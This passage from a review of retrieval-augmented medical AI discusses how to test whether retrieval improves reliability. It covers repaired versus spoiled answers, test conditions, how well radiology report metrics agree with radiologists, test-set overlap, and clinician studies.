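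In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work for text. Their system splits an answer into single facts, searches cancer guidelines again for each one, and rewrites any fact that the guidelines don't support. It also links each fact to the most relevant passages, so a doctor who doubts a fact can check it directly. On questions about 40 real patients from a hospital's cancer conference, reviewers judged that 20 answers improved and 3 got worse. The system caught only 46% of the wrong facts, but 85% of the facts it flagged were wrong.

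Clinicians seem to value citations. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* summarises a randomised study by Carl and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a retrieval system for urological cancers that cites its sources. UroBot scored 84% for verifiability against ChatGPT's 35%, and physicians trusted it more. It also gave more correct recommendations (73% against 50%), so physicians may have trusted it for its better answers as well as its citations.

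Citing sources can be useful even when accuracy stays the same. With GPT-5 as its language model, CORA answered 93.0% of one set of dermatology questions correctly, compared with 92.7% for GPT-5 alone. Chanda and colleagues still see a benefit, because CORA's answers come with sources. Citations can also help when guidelines change. When the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendations for sacituzumab govitecan, a hospital with cited answers could have searched for those that relied on the old guideline instead of rereading every answer about bladder cancer treatment.

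## How to test whether retrieval improves reliability

With GPT-5 as its language model, CORA was barely more accurate than GPT-5 alone. Retrieval may have changed almost none of GPT-5's answers, or it may have corrected many and made nearly as many others wrong. To find out which, researchers have to compare the answers to each question with and without retrieval.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

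Suppose a model gets 760 of 1,000 questions right without retrieval. With retrieval, it corrects 90 of its 240 wrong answers but changes 60 of its 760 right answers to wrong ones. It now has 790 right answers, so accuracy rises from 76% to 79%, but the increase alone doesn't show that retrieval introduced 60 new errors.

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without retrieval, $r$ the share of wrong answers that retrieval repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

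$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s.$$

In the example, $r$ is 37.5% and $s$ is 7.9%. A model that is 95% accurate alone gets 950 answers right and 50 wrong out of 1,000. At the same rates, retrieval repairs about 19 answers and spoils 75, a net loss of about 56 that lowers accuracy to 89.4%. Retrieval breaks even when the model's accuracy alone is $r/(r+s)$, or 83% at these rates. For the 95% model to benefit, retrieval would have to spoil fewer than 2% of its right answers. At the rates Jung and Wang measured for MedGemma's X-ray reports, the break-even accuracy is 67%.

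The calculation assumes that a stronger model has the same two rates as a weaker one, which needs testing. In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for 11 models on multiple-choice questions about photographs of food and other cultural subjects. With the least relevant passages, the models kept only 40% to 60% of their right answers. With the most relevant, they kept 95% to 100% and corrected 80% to 90% of their wrong ones. The largest models, with up to 72 billion parameters, tended to lose fewer right answers but also to correct fewer wrong ones. Retrieval with images helped small models, but once models were large enough, they did as well or better without it. A model that knew the correct answer graded the passages' relevance, so a high grade may partly mean that the passage gave the answer away.

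The harm from retrieval also depends on how the search fails. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), a text-only study, counts only questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval. When all the retrieved text was false, GPT-4o abandoned 56.8% of its right answers and Llama 3.1 56.3%. *IRB* (2026), also on text, found that frontier models mostly kept their correct knowledge when the search went wrong. But in that study the search had failed to find all the right documents, which is different from supplying text that asserts a wrong answer. An unsuitable X-ray report is more like the false text in the first study, because it asserts findings that the patient doesn't have.

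The same accounting applies when a hospital replaces its retriever. *RAGFlip* (2026) compared a keyword search with newer retrievers on text questions. For 143 of 6,484 questions, one of the newer retrievers missed the relevant passage that the keyword search had found. The language model answered only 24 of those 143 correctly with the keyword search's passages, and it got all 24 wrong with the newer retriever's passages.

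Evaluators can also use the counts of changed answers to judge whether a gain could be due to chance. A net gain of 30 answers has a P value of about 0.02 if retrieval repaired 90 answers and spoiled 60, but 0.16 if it repaired 230 and spoiled 200.

### The conditions a test needs

To explain a change in accuracy, researchers need to run the same model on the same questions under several conditions.

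| Condition | What the model receives | What it helps to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | Image and question only | The starting point for counting repaired and spoiled answers |
| Ordinary retrieval | Whatever the retriever finds | The effect in normal use |
| Mismatched retrieval | Material that does not fit the case | How far the model follows unsuitable text |
| Oracle | Evidence chosen with the true answer | How much a better retriever could add |
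| Retrieved material only | Everything except the patient's image | How much the image contributes |

The main experiment by Idoko and colleagues covers three of these conditions. *MRAG-Suite* (2025), a test platform for general images, adds a useful condition in which the correct evidence is mixed with distractors, as it often would be in practice. An oracle condition can overstate how much retrieval could help. Anugraha and colleagues, for example, had a large model write the oracle text for one of their two question sets after seeing the correct answer. Choosing the best item already in the collection gives a more realistic upper limit.

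Removing the patient's image while keeping the retrieved material can show how much the image contributes, but researchers rarely do this. In *TemMed-Bench*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked models 2,000 yes-or-no questions about changes between two chest X-rays of the same patient. The retriever could search 17,144 other pairs of X-rays, each with a report. HealthGPT, a medical model with 14 billion parameters, scored 46.30% without retrieval, 69.90% with a retrieved report and its X-rays, and 68.40% with the retrieved material but not the patient's X-rays. With retrieval, GPT-4o scored 64.85% when given the patient's X-rays and 69.55% without them. Once retrieval was in use, the patient's X-rays therefore added little for HealthGPT and made GPT-4o's answers worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o discounted some of the retrieved information and relied on its own weak reading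 of the X-rays. Their prompt had also told the models not to take a diagnosis directly from the retrieved report. That report usually describes someone else, so it may help mainly by indicating which changes are common.

Fine-tuning also complicates the test, because it improves answers even without retrieval. Researchers can separate the two effects by training one version with retrieved material and one without, then testing each with and without retrieval. HeteroRAG's gain shrinks from 11.4 points to 6.1 when the baseline is a version fine-tuned without retrieval.

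For written reports, another test is to compare the system's output with the top retrieved report, copied unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did this on the two X-ray datasets that MMed-RAG's developers had used. Averaged over BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, the copied reports scored 30.03 on IU-Xray and 23.81 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 29.80 and 18.69 for MMed-RAG. By these measures, MMed-RAG's language model did not improve on retrieval alone.

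Some studies assign each error to a component of the system. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), one rater attributed 35.9% of errors to a search that found no relevant page, 19.7% to a filter that dropped a relevant page, 29.5% to the model misreading a relevant page, and 14.9% to a follow-up search that went off topic. This breakdown suggests where to improve the system, but it doesn't show how many errors retrieval caused, because the model might have made the same errors without retrieval.

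### How well report scores agree with radiologists

A report contains many statements, so researchers usually rely on an automatic score to decide whether retrieval improved it. ReXVal, a standard test of such scores, has 50 MIMIC-CXR examinations with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate. The candidates are real reports on other patients that an automatic score rated close to the patient's true report, so they resemble the output of a system that copies what it retrieves.

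In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) calculated how often each score ranked two candidates for the same X-ray in the same order as the radiologists did. The table gives these percentages, excluding pairs that the score rated equal. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, four-word | 42.2 | 49.1 | 45.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
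| CheXbert F1 | 56.2 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8 | 72.6 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |
| RadRef | 69.8 | 70.2 | 73.1 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L did no better than chance. RadGraph F1 did better than chance only on false findings, and CheXbert F1 only on omissions. A rise in CheXbert F1 is therefore weak evidence that a system hallucinates less. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* reports that, in the test at the hospital in Dalian, RG-MVR produced fewer false-positive labels than the basic model but had a lower CheXbert F1.

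RadFact, GREEN and CRIMSON use a language model to compare the two reports. RadFact checks whether each report supports the other's individual statements, GREEN counts clinically significant errors, and CRIMSON also weighs findings by their importance for the patient. They did better overall, though RadFact was no better than chance on omissions.

ReXVal is small, and it may underrate any score used to select its candidate reports, because the reports a score selects rate highly on that score whatever errors they contain. *RadEval* (2025) used reports written by models and got a different result for BLEU. Across all reports, BLEU and RadGraph had no statistically significant relation to the number of significant errors, and CheXbert scores were higher for reports with more errors. Among reports on the same examination, however, BLEU was one of the best scores. Comparisons across patients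 partly measure how complicated each case is. In ReXVal, report length alone had a correlation of 0.546 with the number of errors.

Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists mark errors in 100 reports by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. On false findings, CRIMSON agreed with each radiologist's ranking about 76% of the time, while neither CheXbert F1 nor RadGraph F1 was reliably better than chance for either radiologist. The two radiologists' rankings matched each other only 57.5% to 71.0% of the time, so the human standard is also uncertain.

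The closest agreement with radiologists so far comes from *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026). Its method lists the findings in both reports, matches them, and counts the clinically significant differences. On ReXVal, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the radiologists' (1 means the same order and 0 no relation), close to the 0.81 between experts. Asking the same language model directly for the number of significant errors worked about as well, at 0.81, but the longer method lets people check each error it counts. Radiologists confirmed 93.6% of those errors but agreed that an error was significant in only 75 of 100 cases.

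Corbière and colleagues also compared models with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal, a baseline that every report-writing study could include. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had an average of 2.53 significant errors. Only three of ten chest X-ray models had significantly fewer, and the best averaged 2.08. In 38 of 41 tests on CT, models did significantly worse than the fixed report. A radiologist might still prefer a draft that finds some of the disease, since the fixed report misses all of it.

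RadRef can detect a finding that both the generated report and the reference miss, because it uses the X-ray itself. MedGemma-27B estimates the probability $I$ of each of 69 findings, partly by answering whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. A report scores $I - \tfrac{3}{4}$ for asserting a finding, $\tfrac{1}{4} - I$ for denying it, and zero for leaving it out. Before the method weights findings by relevance and certainty, asserting a pleural effusion with a probability of 0.80 scores 0.05, and asserting a widened mediastinum with a probability of 0.36 scores −0.39. The method could help detect copied findings, but MedGemma's misreadings affect its scores. On the false findings in the 100 generated reports, the main score was close to chance, at 50.1% and 51.9% for the two radiologists.

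### Yes-or-no questions made from reports

Asking a model questions with known answers avoids having to score a whole report. Researchers often have a language model write the questions from radiologists' reports, which introduces errors. Zhang and colleagues found that 214 of the 2,000 questions GPT-4o wrote for them were not about a change in the patient's condition, and corrected those by hand. Even well-written questions don't test whether the model can decide what to look for, because each one names a finding. There is also usually no question about a finding that the radiologist missed.

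The mix of correct answers in a test also affects scores. Lotfinia and colleagues gave MedGemma-27B only the text of their questions, without the X-rays. On 452 questions about findings that were all present, where always answering "yes" would have scored 100%, it scored 91.8%, more than Gemma 4 scored with the X-rays. On 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix of answers, MedGemma scored 46.4%, less than it would have scored by always answering "no".

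Balanced accuracy averages the share of present findings that the model affirms and the share of absent findings that it denies, so a constant answer always scores 50%. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) calculates it separately for each finding, so that good results on common findings can't hide failures on rare ones.

Tests of retrieval should report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, because retrieval can make a model answer "yes" more often. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 860 of 1,000 questions, roughly the share in RULE's eye questions. Without retrieval, a model correctly answers 60% of the "yes" questions and 80% of the "no" questions. With retrieval, it correctly answers 90% and 40%. Its accuracy rises from 62.8% to 83.0%, but its balanced accuracy falls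 from 70% to 65%.

### Overlap between the collection and the test

Retrieval looks better than it is if the collection contains material too close to the test cases. The most direct overlap is a second film from the same examination, with the same report attached. Other films of the same patient often show the same devices, old surgery and chronic disease. If the whole collection comes from the same hospital as the test cases, the reports also share that hospital's phrasing, which especially raises word-overlap scores.

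Zhang and colleagues divided their data by pairs of films rather than by patient, and for 185 of the 2,000 questions the top retrieved item came from the same patient. When they excluded items from the same patient, HealthGPT's accuracy with retrieved films and reports fell from 69.90% to 69.25%, and GPT-4o's from 64.85% to 64.60%. These are net losses of 13 and 5 correct answers, so patient overlap explains little of the gain from retrieval. The effect could be much larger in a benchmark where the top item more often comes from the same patient.

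One defense of letting a model retrieve a test patient's other films is that doctors also consult a patient's other visits. But when the data are split at random, the collection can include later visits, which a doctor would not have. A fairer test would allow only earlier films and report the result with and without them. Even without the patient's other films, the test images and the collection still come from the same hospital, so researchers also need a test with another hospital's archive.

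Text questions can also overlap with the sources used for retrieval. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested retrieval from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, on 200 questions. Of these, 31 were based on Radiopaedia cases. The main conclusions held in a repeat analysis of the other 169.

### Tests on stronger models

Most of the multimodal results in this field come from models with about seven billion parameters. TemMed-Bench is one of the few medical benchmarks that also test larger commercial models with retrieved cases. The table shows the percentage of its yes-or-no questions that models answered correctly.

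| | No retrieval | Retrieved report | Retrieved report and films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six open models, average | 53.40 | 62.91 | 65.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.30 | 49.95 | 51.40 |
| GPT-4o | 51.65 | 60.10 | 64.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.90 | 58.50 | 58.60 |
| o3 | 64.40 | 66.65 | 65.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.90 | 66.25 | 74.15 |
| o4-mini | 79.15 | 81.80 | 77.80 |

With retrieved reports and films, the open models gained 12.6 points on average and the six commercial models gained 3.7. The most accurate model, o4-mini, gained 2.65 points from reports alone and lost 1.35 when it also received the films. Without counts of how many wrong answers retrieval corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong, it is hard to tell whether such small changes are more than chance. Zhang and colleagues later tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only without retrieval. These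 three models scored between 50.35% and 66.10%, well below o4-mini.

In Yang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments on planted reports, GPT-5's results with the clean collections are more favourable to retrieval. Undoing the paper's rescaling gives an accuracy on the IU-Xray questions of about 94.1% without retrieval and 97.0% with it. Retrieval must therefore have corrected almost half of GPT-5's errors while spoiling few right answers. This shows that a model with high accuracy can still benefit from retrieval. The invented 95% model above shows only what would happen if the rates stayed the same.

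Retrieval can also help a capable model a great deal when the answer depends on a particular document. In *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025), GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.879 with retrieval and 0.486 without when choosing imaging tests according to American College of Radiology guidelines. The task uses no images, and it scores answers by their agreement with the guidelines, so a system that looks them up has an advantage.

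*PetQA* (2026) tested 11 models on veterinary questions with images. Retrieval improved factual accuracy for 8 of the 11, but ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, fell for 8 of the 11. This is another sign that word overlap is a poor guide to correctness. In one case, irrelevant retrieved text led a model to ignore the image and give a wrong diagnosis.

Newer models also make it harder to find questions that test whether a model uses the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in Italian clinical questions with blank ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 points, while that of GPT-5-mini, Gemini and Claude fell by between 2.4 and 8.5. GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy with the original images, at 88.0%. On questions that a model can answer without the image, comparing its answers with and without retrieval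 would mostly test how well it reasons from text.

No published study seems to have tested the newest models on medical images with and without retrieved cases, so their repair and spoil rates on this task are unknown. Corbière and colleagues, for example, used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to judge other models' reports.

### Studies with clinicians and patients

The missing comparisons are part of a wider pattern. Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies from January 2024 to May 2026 to examine how researchers evaluate medical retrieval systems, mainly text-based ones. They published this scoping review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2026 as *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*.

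| What the study reported | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Offline testing only | 140 of 157 |
| A separate test of the retriever | 47 of 157 |
| Whether retrieved evidence supported the output | 41 of 157 |
| Whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 |
| A formal safety evaluation | 45 of 157 |
| Human evaluation | 94 of 157 |
| Agreement between the human raters | 26 of those 94 |
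| A trial in a realistic workflow | 17 of 157 |
| A prospective clinical study | 2 of 157 |
| Monitoring in actual use | 3 of 157 |

In 110 of the studies, readers can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad search or from the model misusing good search results. Neither of the two prospective studies tested the retriever separately. Only seven studies involved questions about medical images, and six involved medical imaging more broadly. Zhao and colleagues counted which tests researchers reported, but didn't assess how well the tests were done or whether retrieval helped. Their database search required terms related to evaluation, so studies with little evaluation were probably less likely to appear.

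No prospective study of a multimodal retrieval system seems to have been published. The nearest evidence is the physicians' review of RG-MVR's reports on 22 examinations, which compared finished drafts and did not measure their effect on anyone's decisions. Corbière and colleagues propose a reader study of how much reading and editing time a draft saves. To isolate the effect of retrieval, the study would need to give radiologists drafts from the same model with and without retrieval. It would also need to count the errors left in the signed reports, as well as measure the time.

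Such a study would have to be large. If 5% of signed reports contained a significant error and retrieval reduced this to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
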